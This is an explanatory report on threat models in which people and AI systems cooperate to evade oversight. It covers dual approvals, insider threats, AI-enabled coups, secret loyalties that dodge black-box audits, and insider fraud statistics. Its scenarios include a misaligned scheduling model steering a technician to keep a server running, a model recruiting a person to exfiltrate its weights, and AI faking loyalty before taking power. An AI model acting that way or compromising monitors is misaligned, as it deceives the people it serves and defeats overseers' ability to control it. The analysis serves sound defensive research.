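# Threat models in which people and AI systems cooperate to evade oversight

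## What it means for people and AI systems to evade oversight together

Oversight is the set of checks by which an organisation watches, reviews and can stop what its staff and its AI systems do. Staff review what an AI system has done, managers approve its large actions before they happen, and somebody has the authority to switch it off. Organisations keep much the same checks on their employees. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) treats oversight as part of the safety, security and accountability arrangements around an AI system, because organisations expect overseers to notice and reduce risks.

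A threat model is a written account of the opponent such checks are meant to stop, including who might attack, what they want, and what access and abilities they have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind build one for people who might use a powerful AI system to cause harm. They work out what the system can do, what sort of person might exploit it and what that person would do next, until they have a realistic path from ability to damage. If a threat model leaves out some kind of attacker, the tests built on it give no evidence about that attacker.

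Most threat models for AI contain a single adversary, either a person who exploits an AI system or an AI system that acts against the people running it. But a person and an AI system can also work together. An employee may help a model get past a check, or a model may guide an employee who already has access. A mixed team consists of at least one person and one AI system whose combined actions serve an end that oversight exists to prevent. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell et al., 2026) allows for a person and an AI agent who collude to escape required human oversight, and notes that the dominant view of such oversight assumes an honest human.

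### A payment that needs two approvals

Suppose a firm sends payments above £10,000 only if one employee enters them and a different employee approves them. This arrangement follows the principle of separation of duties, under which no single party can complete a sensitive action alone. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a paycheck, which one person should prepare and another authorise. A companion entry, NIST's *dual authorization*, also requires each of the two people to be capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorised step, so a second signature from someone who cannot tell a good payment from a bad one is not enough.

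The rule makes fraud harder to arrange but still possible. According to the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a dishonest user has to collude with at least one other user. That user has to find and approach a colleague, who might refuse or report the attempt.

If an AI assistant enters the payments and a human clerk approves them, there are still two parties and two steps. But if the clerk reads only the assistant's summary, the approval just repeats the assistant's judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines defence-in-depth as several layers of independent safeguards, so that others hold when one fails. Most of the trouble with mixed teams of people and AI systems is that their safeguards may not be independent.

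### Insiders

The clerk and the assistant are both insiders, in a broad sense of the word. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. An insider threat is the possibility that an insider will use that access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". CISA also has a category of collusive threats, in which insiders work with someone outside the organisation.

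Other writers define "insider" more narrowly. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) counts a person as an insider only if they break the organisation's trust through conduct that could do harm, and notes that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines insider risk as authorised access combined with damaging action. Neither element depends on malice, and the paper finds both in AI models that government agencies deploy. In the neutral sense, an insider is any person or system with authorised access to an organisation's information, equipment or people. This sense is more useful for teams that include both people and AI systems, because the honest members of staff matter as much as the dishonest ones.

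### Misuse, misalignment and the tests for each

Misuse is harm that a person intends and an AI system helps cause. Misalignment is a model pursuing goals that its developer or operator did not intend. Shah and colleagues separate the two by whether the user or the AI has the bad intent, arguing that defences against bad people differ a good deal from defences against bad machines. They have two further categories: mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing it, and structural risks, where many parties interact badly and no single one is at fault.

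Solving misalignment might not prevent misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) explains that alignment techniques could be good enough to make a system follow instructions reliably and still leave it unable to resist a user with a harmful goal. A dishonest employee could use such a system as an accomplice. The paper also suggests a trade-off, in which a less agentic system (one less inclined to act on its own goals) carries a lower risk of misalignment but a higher risk of misuse.

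Evaluators use different measures for each danger. For misuse, they often measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related idea, marginal risk, which is the extra risk that releasing a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The two have different baselines, so a model may give a novice a great deal of uplift but add little marginal risk if an older model would have helped just as much. Uplift compares a person's performance with and without a model, but doesn't measure how much better a model would do with a person's help.

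Red-teaming means testing a system by having people or models play the adversary. Shah and colleagues would give the red team advantages that a real attacker might lack, such as full knowledge of the defences, to make up for the greater effort a determined attacker might make. They would also keep the red team separate from the team that built the defences, so that the two do not share blind spots. A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold even if the model were trying to defeat them. This work borrows from computer security and treats the AI system as an untrusted insider.

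### Who holds the aim, and who holds the access

Mixed teams can be sorted fairly well by who has the harmful aim (the person, the model, or both) and who has the access that the plan needs. The example of the office with the two approvals can illustrate every combination.

| | The person has the access | The model has the access | Both have access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The person holds the aim** | A clerk plans a fraud with a chatbot from outside the firm | An outsider directs the firm's own assistant, which can make payments | A clerk has the firm's assistant enter a false payment, then approves it |
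| **The model holds the aim** | An outside chatbot persuades a clerk to release money | The firm's assistant sends an outside courier on an errand that serves its own end | The firm's assistant enters a false payment and a clerk approves it in good faith |
| **Both hold an aim** | A clerk and an outside chatbot work towards a transfer that each pursues | An outsider and the firm's assistant strike a bargain | A clerk and the firm's assistant supply one approval each, for separate ends |

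In the bottom row, the person and the model can have different goals, as long as they agree on the next step. A clerk may want money while the model pursues another end that the same transfer happens to serve. Shah and colleagues describe such a case, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company. They class it as both misuse and misalignment.

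Some cases do not fit neatly into the table. A model with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated purpose, pursues an aim that someone gave it. That person may have done so long before the model acts and may be absent when it does. Access is also a matter of degree. It includes badges, passwords and knowledge of how the organisation runs. An assistant may have far more access than any one employee, since, as Martin and Mercer point out, organisations deploy such systems because they can process large volumes of data. When neither party has a harmful aim, as when an assistant enters a wrong figure and a tired clerk approves it, the result is an accident rather than the work of an adversary, and ordinary testing and safety engineering are the right response.

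### Willing, coerced and unwitting people

An accomplice is whichever party helps. A human accomplice may be willing, coerced or unwitting. A willing accomplice knows roughly what the plan is and joins it for money, conviction, a grudge or convenience. A coerced accomplice also knows this but acts under threat. An unwitting accomplice takes part without understanding what the act is for. Practitioners who work on human insiders make similar distinctions. One security executive in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) says that an insider may be compromised, coerced, or wholly unaware of helping an attacker.

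Martin and Mercer describe the same differences with two scales, one for how deliberate the insider's actions are and one for how far somebody else directs them. The scales help show that an insider's position can change. A clerk who approves an odd payment in good faith, learns the truth, and then keeps quiet for fear of dismissal has gone from unwitting to something close to coerced, without any new contact from anyone.

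How a model gets a person's help affects what kind of accomplice that person becomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines persuasion as changing beliefs through communication, whether by argument, emotion or appeals to authority. It defines manipulation as changing beliefs or behaviour without the person's full awareness, and deception as systematically inducing false beliefs. Someone the model persuades without hiding the facts is a willing accomplice, while someone it deceives is an unwitting one and would probably stop on learning the truth. A warning to staff or a second look at the paperwork may therefore be enough to stop the deceived clerk from helping, but it will not stop the willing clerk. The coerced clerk mainly needs a safe way to report the threat.

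### A tool or a partner

The corresponding question about the model is harder because it depends on what a model can know. Shah and colleagues deliberately use a broad definition, in which a system "knowingly" causes harm when the harm comes from something within the system or its training that the system could in principle predict, even if the model cannot put it into words. Researchers might find such knowledge, for instance, by training a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity. By contrast, they count it as a mistake when a model jokes about death to a user who, unknown to the model, is at a funeral, because the fact that made the joke hurtful lay wholly outside the system.

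Martin and Mercer are more reluctant to speak of intent. They would equate a language model's intent with its design or instructions, though they allow that intent might also emerge unplanned. In 2025 they argued that misleading output from such models was not a sign of deceitful intent. A threat model doesn't have to settle this dispute, but it does have to describe behaviour and distinguish at least three cases. A model asked to draft a false invoice may have no information that the invoice is false, which makes it a tool, in much the same position as the unwitting clerk. It may have that information and draft the invoice because a user asked. Or it may draft the invoice and then, unasked, do other things that serve the fraud, which makes it a partner.

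The obedient model in the middle is the disputed case. The case counts as misuse because the user is plainly an adversary, but it also meets Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment because the model knowingly caused harm that its developer did not intend. They say outright that their risk areas are not mutually exclusive. For an organisation, the practical difference is whether the danger ends when the person stops. Taking away a dishonest clerk's account is enough if the AI is only a tool, but an AI partner with its own access may carry on.

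### What each side brings

A purchasing officer might want to steer contracts to a relative's company. She has a badge, ten years of good standing, and evenings when nobody at work can see what she does, but she knows little about contract law and doesn't have time to study four years of tenders. A model can read all of them overnight, explain what a plausible bid looks like and write one. Before such models existed, she would have needed help from a lawyer or an accountant, who might have gone to the police. Shah and colleagues list this among the ways AI could worsen misuse, because a bad actor needs less help from other people as more actions become automatic.

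In the other direction, suppose a freight company's scheduling model has come to pursue a goal of its own, which requires an old server to stay running past its removal date. The model can't physically intervene, but it can see the maintenance calendar and who does what, and it can message every technician in the building at once. One technician receives a reasonable request to leave the server plugged in, and he does. He has unknowingly provided the physical access the model lacked, and nobody is likely to question him because he appears to be doing his job.

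Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* draws a similar contrast between people, who can act physically and have unmonitored time, and AI systems, which can take many more actions and may be more capable. Martin and Mercer expect the physical gap to narrow as robots and drones improve. They also point to a difference that may last longer. The law can punish a person, but it remains unclear whether anyone could hold an AI system accountable in a meaningful sense, so fear of prison may deter only the person.

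### From one adversary to two

Results obtained against a lone adversary may not carry over to a person and an AI system working together. Shah and colleagues expect defences against misuse and defences against misalignment to both remain worth having when the two dangers combine, and they leave defences specific to the combination to future work. That is a sensible starting assumption, but simple arithmetic shows how it could be wrong.

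Suppose that in tests the clerk approves one false payment in 50 and a screening model passes one in 100. If their errors are independent, one false payment in 5,000 gets past both (1/50 × 1/100). But if the clerk relies on the model's summary and so approves the false payments that the model passes, the rate can rise to one in 100, which is fifty times higher. In general, two checks with failure rates *p* and *q* fail together at a rate of *pq* if they are independent, and at a rate as high as the smaller of *p* and *q* if they are not. Even this upper limit assumes that the individual failure rates stay the same as in testing. The clerk's rate came from tests with an unaided fraudster, and one who uses a model to write the covering letter may succeed more often.

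A person and a model working together may also be less able to evade oversight than one of them alone. They have to communicate, and their messages leave traces. The person may lose the will to continue, or the model may refuse. Parties with a common goal often fail to align their actions, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls miscoordination. Calculation alone cannot show whether working together helps or hinders evasion of a given safeguard. A tester would have to run the same attack with the person alone, the model alone and both together, then compare the pair's result with the better of the two solo results.

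## Theoretical analyses of why a mixed team is a different adversary

As the payment example showed, the failure rates of two checks multiply only if the checks fail independently. Most real pairs of checks are partly dependent, and a short formula shows how much this raises the chance that both fail.

Let *m₁* be the probability that the first check misses a harmful act, and *m₂* the probability that the second misses it when it is working honestly. Let *c* be the chance that the second check is compromised, meaning that it will pass the act whatever the evidence. For the act to get through, the first check must miss it. The second must then either be compromised, with probability *c*, or be honest and miss the act anyway, with probability *(1 − c)m₂*. The joint miss rate is therefore:

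*m₁[(1 − c)m₂ + c]*

The table gives some values for a first check that misses 10% of harmful acts. The figures are illustrative and do not come from a real organisation.

| Chance that the second check is compromised (*c*) | Joint miss rate if the second check honestly misses 10% | Joint miss rate if it honestly misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
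| 100% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle column, a 2% chance of compromise raises the joint miss rate only slightly, but a 20% chance nearly triples it. In the last column, the organisation has made its second check ten times more accurate. This cuts the joint miss rate tenfold if there is no risk of compromise, but by only about a quarter if the risk is 20%, because the rate can never go below *m₁* times *c*. An organisation therefore gains more from keeping its second check honest than from making it more accurate once *c* is higher than the check's honest miss rate, which is 10% in the middle column and 1% in the last.

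The formula assumes that the first check is honest and that *c* is independent of which acts reach the second check. A mixed team may break the independence assumption. If one reviewer in fifty is corrupt and the organisation assigns reviewers at random, *c* is 2%. If the plotters can choose a corrupt reviewer for their work, *c* is 100% for that work, whatever the average across the staff.

### Spare engines and extra guards

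Engineers have found the same problem in machinery. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several components at once, such as a fire that destroys both a pump and its backup. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a presentation for NASA, Jones (2025) explains that duplication cannot bring the chance of total failure below the chance of a common-cause failure. Jones says that common causes typically account for about a tenth of all failures, and finds that having more than two or three identical units usually adds little. Hark, Britton and colleagues, also writing for NASA, examined launch-vehicle systems that work as long as one of two components does, and compared the effect of independent failures with that of the "beta factor", the share of failures that have a common cause.

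Even a tenth makes joint failure much more likely. Suppose each of two components fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 uses. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, that cause alone disables both once in 1,000 uses, ten times as often. Jones recommends components that use different technologies, come from different makers and don't share power, controls or a location. In the payments office, the equivalent would be a clerk who opens the original invoice and ignores the assistant's summary.

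Unlike pumps, guards sometimes take bribes. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warned that this could make the sites less secure, partly because a larger force is more likely to include an infiltrator. If one guard in 100 works for the enemy, a force of five has about a 5% chance of containing a traitor and a force of twenty about an 18% chance. Sagan also argued that guards who know that others are watching may watch less carefully, and that managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

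Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* turns these ideas into a computer simulation in which the authorities hire guards whenever security falls below a target. Without infiltrators, security rose to the target and stayed there. With infiltrators and no added capacity to supervise the new guards, security rose at first but fell before reaching the target. The authorities then hired still more guards, which reduced security further until the budget ran out. Less careful watching also reduced security. Because the simulation is built on Sagan's hypotheses, it shows that they are consistent with one another but provides little evidence about how real guard forces behave.

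Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force also makes new defences possible. A very small force may not have enough people to require two at every critical task (Russia's nuclear weapons guards use three). One turncoat is a serious problem among five defenders facing three attackers, but probably not among twenty. Bunn also showed that Sagan's result depended heavily on one assumption. In Sagan's model, each extra guard took 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six was useless. When Bunn had each extra guard reduce effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force did much better and never collapsed. No public data showed which version was right, and Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage.

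Sagan was calculating the chance that at least one person is corrupt. Under a two-person rule, the relevant chance is that both people present are corrupt. If each has a one in 100 chance of being corrupt, independently of the other, that chance is one in 10,000. Independence may be a roughly correct assumption for two employees chosen at random, but it is much less likely to hold for two copies of one AI model, since any hidden aim or blind spot that training gave to one is probably in the other. Twenty copies of a model checking each other's work may therefore protect a firm against such flaws no better than one copy would.

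### Overseers as targets

An attacker can also raise the chance of compromise. *Secure human oversight of AI*, by researchers at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and two academic partners, applies the usual methods of computer security to the people who oversee AI systems. Overseers have greater privileges than the system they watch, so an attacker who controls an overseer can do more than one who only misuses the system. The paper's possible attackers include criminals, foreign governments and AI agents.

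On this account, an overseer must understand the system well enough to spot trouble, have the power to intervene, be in control of their own actions, and want the oversight to succeed. Bribery changes what the overseer wants, while coercion takes away their control without changing what they want. Deception and tampering undermine their understanding, and an attack on the network can cut off their power to intervene. If someone steals an overseer's login details, the records will show the overseer taking every harmful step. The overseer has done nothing wrong, but the oversight is as compromised as if they had taken a bribe.

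The paper recommends using practice exercises to train overseers to recognise manipulation, and preparing them to respond to threats. It calls for secure channels for whistleblowers, clear policies on conflicts of interest and a duty to disclose them. It also recommends encryption, monitoring for intruders, openness about the components and data behind an AI system, and continuous red-teaming. In the formula, training should mainly reduce honest misses, while rules on conflicts of interest should reduce *c*. Whistleblowing channels make it riskier to approach an overseer at all. The researchers describe their list as a minimum and leave it to later studies to assess how well the measures work. They add that AI tools built to help overseers may become targets themselves.

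### The difficulty of finding a partner

So far the reader has been free to set *c* as high as they like. A good argument for setting it low is that anyone looking for an accomplice risks being reported.

Suppose that each person approached makes a report with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* approaches all go unreported is then:

*(1 − r)ⁿ*

For illustration, if *r* is 30% and the plotter approaches five people, the chance that none of them reports the plotter is about 17%. So even when most people would keep quiet, the plotter is more likely than not to be reported after approaching just two people.

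A plotter needs people to agree, not just to stay silent. Suppose 5% of people would agree, 30% would report the approach, and 65% would refuse and say nothing. A plotter who keeps asking until someone agrees or reports has a one in seven chance (5 ÷ 35) of finding an accomplice before being reported. The chance of finding three is one in 343. This calculation makes conspiracies that need many willing people look very fragile, though records of actual insider cases are a better guide to how often people collude.

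The calculation also assumes independence, and that assumption can fail in the same way. If each person approached had a 60% chance of reporting it in half of all organisations, and nobody reported in the other half because staff didn't trust the managers who would receive the report, the average would still be 30%. But the chance that five approaches go unreported would be about 50%, nearly all of it from the organisations where nobody reports. Plotters also tend to know which colleagues have a grudge or a debt, so they don't choose whom to approach at random.

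The difficulty may be even greater between a person and an AI system. Redwood Research expects that a spy on the staff and a model secretly working against its developer would struggle to find each other safely if the company regularly tested both with fake invitations to collude. This argument applies to partners who each have a secret to protect, and is weaker when the model simply does what it is told. An obedient model need not share the person's aim or even know it, and the person can rephrase a refused request as often as they like. The risk to the person then depends on whether anybody reviews the logs.

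Unwitting helpers weaken the argument most. The technician in the earlier example, who left a server plugged in because a scheduling model asked him to, had nothing to report. If only 2% of people find such a request strange enough to mention, all five requests in a set of five go unreported about 90% of the time. But unwitting helpers will only do what an innocent person would do, and one who later works out what happened becomes a witness. Each request also leaves a record, and somebody may eventually connect them.

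Coercion also weakens the protection that reporting provides, because coerced helpers are afraid to speak. If threats cut the rate of reporting from 30% to 10%, the chance that five approaches go unreported rises from 17% to 59%. Threats might instead increase reporting, since they give victims a strong reason to seek help, but much depends on whether victims have someone safe to tell. Experiments are needed to measure how far models can persuade or pressure people. The arithmetic shows only that the protection shrinks quickly when people do not recognise an approach or do not dare to report it.

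### Coups without conspirators

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in 2025. The paper examines what would happen if seizing control of a country no longer required many willing people, as it usually has.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in established democracies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar attribute this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Even a dictator depends on troops, civil servants and ordinary workers, any of whom may refuse, work slowly or tell someone. Building a private army takes many people a long time, so it is almost impossible to keep secret. The recruitment argument is strongest in these conditions, because the plot needs thousands of accomplices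 and one report may end it.

The report's central claim is that AI labour could remove the need for human supporters in a coup. It considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack, along with robots that can replace soldiers and factory workers. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of such a system. If copies did the planning, the research and eventually the fighting, the coup's leaders would need to persuade few people, and few could blow the whistle. The armed forces would not have to be fully automated, because some past coups needed only a few battalions and a way to keep the rest from intervening.

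One of the report's three main sources of risk is that AI systems in an institution might be loyal to its leader. This requires no secrecy and, at the outset, perhaps no bad intent. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots will follow an illegal order, even though the officials who bought them were never part of a plot.

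Another danger is that AI systems might have secret loyalties. The authors think the principal, meaning the person or group such a system serves, is most likely to be an executive at a leading AI company, but it could be a government official or a foreign power. The remaining danger is exclusive access, in which a few people can use far more capable AI than everyone else. This could happen for legitimate reasons. Training costs may leave only a few companies at the frontier, a company may restrict access to a dangerous model for safety, and automated research may leave only senior managers in charge of the AI systems doing the work.

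Each of these makes the others worse. If a company's AI researchers answer only to its chief executive, nobody is in a position to object if the executive wants future systems to have a secret loyalty. If that company is also far ahead of its competitors, outside auditors may lack the tools to find the loyalty. And if one company's AI helps to design most of a country's military systems, those systems may all share the same weaknesses, which would be an example of Sagan's common-mode error.

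In most of these scenarios, the person has the aim and the model does the work. But the paper argues that the risk doesn't depend on whether developers can align AI reliably. If they can, the systems may serve a would-be dictator faithfully. If they can't, and the systems only pretend to be loyal, a coup might succeed and last until the AI took power for itself, in which case the coup leader would have unknowingly helped it do so.

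### Objections to the coup argument

One objection is that governments and the public would insist on AI systems that follow the law. The paper agrees that there would be such pressure, especially in the military, but argues that it would probably not be enough. Leaders have legitimate authority and can push for obedience, a crisis may cut scrutiny short, and correct behaviour is hard to specify. For example, a system may have to decide what to do when two branches of government disagree about what the constitution allows. Training it to follow a committee's rulings would give the committee the power to stage a coup, while letting it interpret the constitution for itself might leave it open to a loophole that nobody foresaw.

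Plotters may also still need accomplices during the transition to full automation, which won't happen overnight. The people who build, buy and install the systems could notice what is going on. In April 2025 the report said it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, partly because it would take so much technical work. It expected that obstacle to disappear once AI systems did the research. Its argument is therefore strongest for an organisation that has already replaced most of its staff. While people still do most of the work, the difficulty of recruiting accomplices protects against coups as it does against fraud.

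AI workers might also refuse. A developer can train them to turn down illegal orders and report them, even though a machine has no obvious equivalent of a soldier's reluctance to fire on civilians. Several of the report's proposals amount to rebuilding the check that human helpers used to provide. It recommends that AI systems follow the law, decline to help anyone get around a developer's security or create secret loyalties, and alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. But harmful and legitimate requests can look alike. For example, lobbying is legal, and a researcher studying how to detect secret loyalties may need to create one. For such cases, the report suggests that companies either allow the work, log it, and later compare the log with the official duties of whoever asked, or require several people to approve it.

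Other proposals keep people in the chain of command. Different groups of autonomous weapons could answer to different officers, so that a general would still need human subordinates to command a large force. Or several people could have to approve orders to a large force, and courts might be able to veto them. Governments could buy military AI from more than one developer. Within AI companies, separate human teams could control separate stages of development even after AI systems can do all of it. Security measures would have to bind the most senior executives, and each company would appoint a red team to try to defeat these measures under realistic conditions.

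An aspiring dictator might abolish these safeguards, but the paper argues that one person could not remove some of them, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government. Others would have powerful defenders, especially if they reduce productivity only slightly. The paper also argues that many people who would seize power if given an easy opportunity would never work to create one, so removing easy opportunities might prevent most attempts.

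Some measures against coups make other dangers worse. Sharing advanced capabilities widely prevents one group from monopolising them, but may give terrorists access to them. A single national AI project might be easier to protect from foreign spies, but could leave the country dependent on one supplier that nobody else is competent to check. The report opposes centralisation unless other risks make it necessary. Its judgements are based on scenarios. The AI systems it describes were well beyond those of 2025, so it had no direct evidence of how often a coup attempt using them would succeed.

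### Finding a secret loyalty

Researchers have begun to test the part of this argument that concerns secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) counts a loyalty as secret when nobody has disclosed it to the model's operators, auditors or users. Overt loyalties, such as instructions in a published document on how a model should behave, are open to public criticism, market pressure and regulation. Those remedies require somebody to know about the loyalty, so the paper calls for technical research on secret loyalties.

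Loyalties can differ in how often they operate and in how much they leave the model to decide. A narrow one might produce a single fixed response in rare circumstances, while a broad one would have the model look for opportunities to act on it in everything it does. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, the researchers' summary, gives a partial example from a deployed system. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said this was unintended. If so, it would not count as a secret loyalty under the summary's definition, which requires that someone cause the behaviour on purpose, but the model was still favouring one person's opinions without telling its users.

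Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested detection directly in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model, at three sizes from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Under narrow conditions the models encouraged users towards extreme and harmful actions that favoured a particular politician, and otherwise they behaved as ordinary assistants. The researchers then ran several black-box audits, in which the auditor studies a model's responses but can't examine its internal workings, and gave the auditor five different levels of prior knowledge. Asking the model directly never revealed its loyalty. Auditors who did not know whom the model served could hardly tell it from an ordinary one. Knowing the politician's name helped, but detection remained low overall.

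This is good evidence that an auditor shouldn't rely on conversation alone to find a narrow loyalty. The models were small by the standards of 2026, and the result does not extend to auditors who can inspect a model's internals or all of its training data, which is the kind of access Forethought had asked for in 2025. The result also doesn't cover broad loyalties, which are more dangerous but might also be noticeable more often. In their summary, Kwon and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build a broad loyalty with current methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of test cases, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. None of the models reveals its behaviour when asked, so researchers can use them to compare auditing techniques fairly.

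Other defences also have gaps. According to Kwon and colleagues' summary, inspecting the content of training data is not enough by itself, and a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers examining a model's internals may find it hard to distinguish loyalty to a person from ordinary knowledge about that person. Good monitoring while the model is in use could limit it to subtle, low-stakes actions. But someone with enough access to give the model a loyalty might also have enough to compromise the monitor, and *c* would then be close to 100%. Kwon and colleagues recommend obtaining monitoring and evaluation tools from sources independent of the system they check, and controlling everyone's access to the training process, including executives' access.

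*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) is more hopeful, and argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. A secret loyalty has a human author, who must at some point tell an AI researcher what to do in something close to plain language. Defenders can therefore read the humans' messages, which may be far easier than following the work of a very capable machine. If they catch the author, they can dismiss or prosecute them, whereas an accidental fault in training may recur. There are also few plausible principals. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority names, or between 500 and 2,000 if every insider with access to training is included.

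Lamerton and Roger's results count somewhat against this last point, since their auditors missed most cases even when they knew the name. Reading the messages will also fail if their author is an executive who has demanded unmonitored access, the person Forethought worries about most.

Banerjee also argues that if one company's model secretly serves a particular person, a competitor's model probably doesn't, because a single principal is unlikely to have penetrated both companies. A government could therefore have models from several developers check one another's work. Suppose each of two developers has a 2% chance of having produced a secretly loyal model. If the causes are separate, the chance that both have done so is one in 2,500. If one actor has access to both companies, it may be as high as one in 50. With the same 2% rate for accidental misalignment, the chance that both models are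 misaligned could well be closer to one in 50, since all developers face the same technical problem and may fail at it together.

Cross-checking also needs several developers of similar ability. Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull well ahead of the rest, which would leave no equal to check its models.

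## What the record of human insiders shows about collusion

The formula for two checks needs a realistic estimate of the chance of compromise. Case files and fraud surveys give some idea of how often employees collude against their employer, how much they take and who finds out. Most of this evidence concerns fraud, where losses are easy to count.

### How the two rules work, and how collusion defeats them

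The payment example needed only two people, but separation of duties in a firm's accounts usually divides the work into authorising a purchase, handling the goods or money, recording what happened, and checking the records afterwards. When a firm buys laptops, for example, a manager approves the order, a storeroom worker signs for the delivery, a bookkeeper enters the invoice, and somebody else later compares the books with the bank statement and the shelves. Each person keeps a record that would contradict another person's lie, so if the manager approves an invoice for laptops that never arrive, the storeroom has no delivery note to match it.

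A two-person rule requires two authorised people to carry out a step together, such as opening a vault. Each must be able to spot a wrong move, and neither may be there alone. The rule depends mainly on what the second person sees at the time, whereas separation of duties also leaves records that somebody can compare later.

If the storeroom worker joins the manager's scheme, the order and the delivery note match, so the bookkeeper notices nothing wrong. A stock count could still expose the theft, so the pair must either recruit whoever does the count or hope that nobody checks. A two-person rule offers less protection against collusion, because once both people in the vault agree to steal, only a check by someone outside can reveal the theft.

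A manager can also use their authority to waive a second person's check, without corrupting anyone. In *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE, 2026), investigators named the override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases, and a lack of controls in 33%. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), from CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, found that managers who committed fraud at US financial firms did involve their subordinates, but mostly without the subordinates' knowledge. Only one case of collusion included a manager. A count of conspiracies would miss these unwitting accomplices, even though the second check failed just as badly.

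### How often insiders collude, and what it costs

ACFE's 2026 figures come from an online survey of certified fraud examiners conducted between July and September 2025. Each respondent described the largest case of fraud by an employee, manager or owner that they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be over, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, which covered 143 countries and territories.

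| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Middle half of losses | Median loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 | $4,600 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1.6 million | $27,000 |

About half of the cases involved collusion, and the typical loss was almost six times higher with three or more people than with one. But the ranges overlap considerably, and a quarter of lone offenders took more than $250,000. Among the frauds that came to light, the median duration was 12 months regardless of how many people took part, so groups typically took money faster.

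ACFE suggests that groups do more damage partly because they can get around controls. Its earlier *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016) also suggested that a group has to steal more because it splits the proceeds more ways. The 2016 figures fit this quite well. The median loss was $85,000 for one person, $150,000 for two, $220,000 for three and $294,000 for four. Dividing these medians by headcount is crude, but it gives between $73,000 and $75,000 per person for the groups, slightly less than a lone offender took. Only groups of five or more, with a median of $633,000, may have taken much more per person. Rank may matter too, since the comparison by group size doesn't adjust for it. In 2026, frauds by owners and executives cost a median of $475,000, against $50,000 for ordinary employees.

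Many accomplices worked outside the victim's organisation. In the 2026 survey, 48% of accomplices were fellow employees, 29% were suppliers and 11% were customers. Losses were higher when the accomplice was a supplier or customer than when they were a fellow employee. Dividing duties within a firm does little to stop an accomplice at a supplier, who can provide paperwork that looks genuine to everyone in the office.

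CERT's study gives a much lower rate of collusion. Cummings and colleagues examined 67 frauds by insiders and 13 by outsiders, using US Secret Service files, court records, news reports and interviews with investigators. All the frauds dated from 2005 or later, and all but one of the insider cases ended in a finding of guilt. Thirteen of the insiders had colluded, nine of them only with outsiders, one only with other insiders and three with both. Forty had acted alone, and the files did not show whether the other 14 had colluded.

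The study reports a collusion rate of 16%, or 13 of 80 cases. But 13 other cases were frauds by outsiders, with no malicious insider who could have colluded. The rate is 19% among the 67 insider cases, and 25% among the 53 of those where it is known whether there was collusion.

Even 25% is well below the figures that CERT's parent body, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), gave the US Congress in 2011. It said that almost half of malicious insiders in financial services had colluded with outsiders and that a third had recruited other insiders. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that they found less internal collusion than in some of their earlier work. Since the same institute produced both sets of figures for the same industry, the gap probably reflects which cases each set included. These figures don't provide a reliable single rate of collusion to use in a formula.

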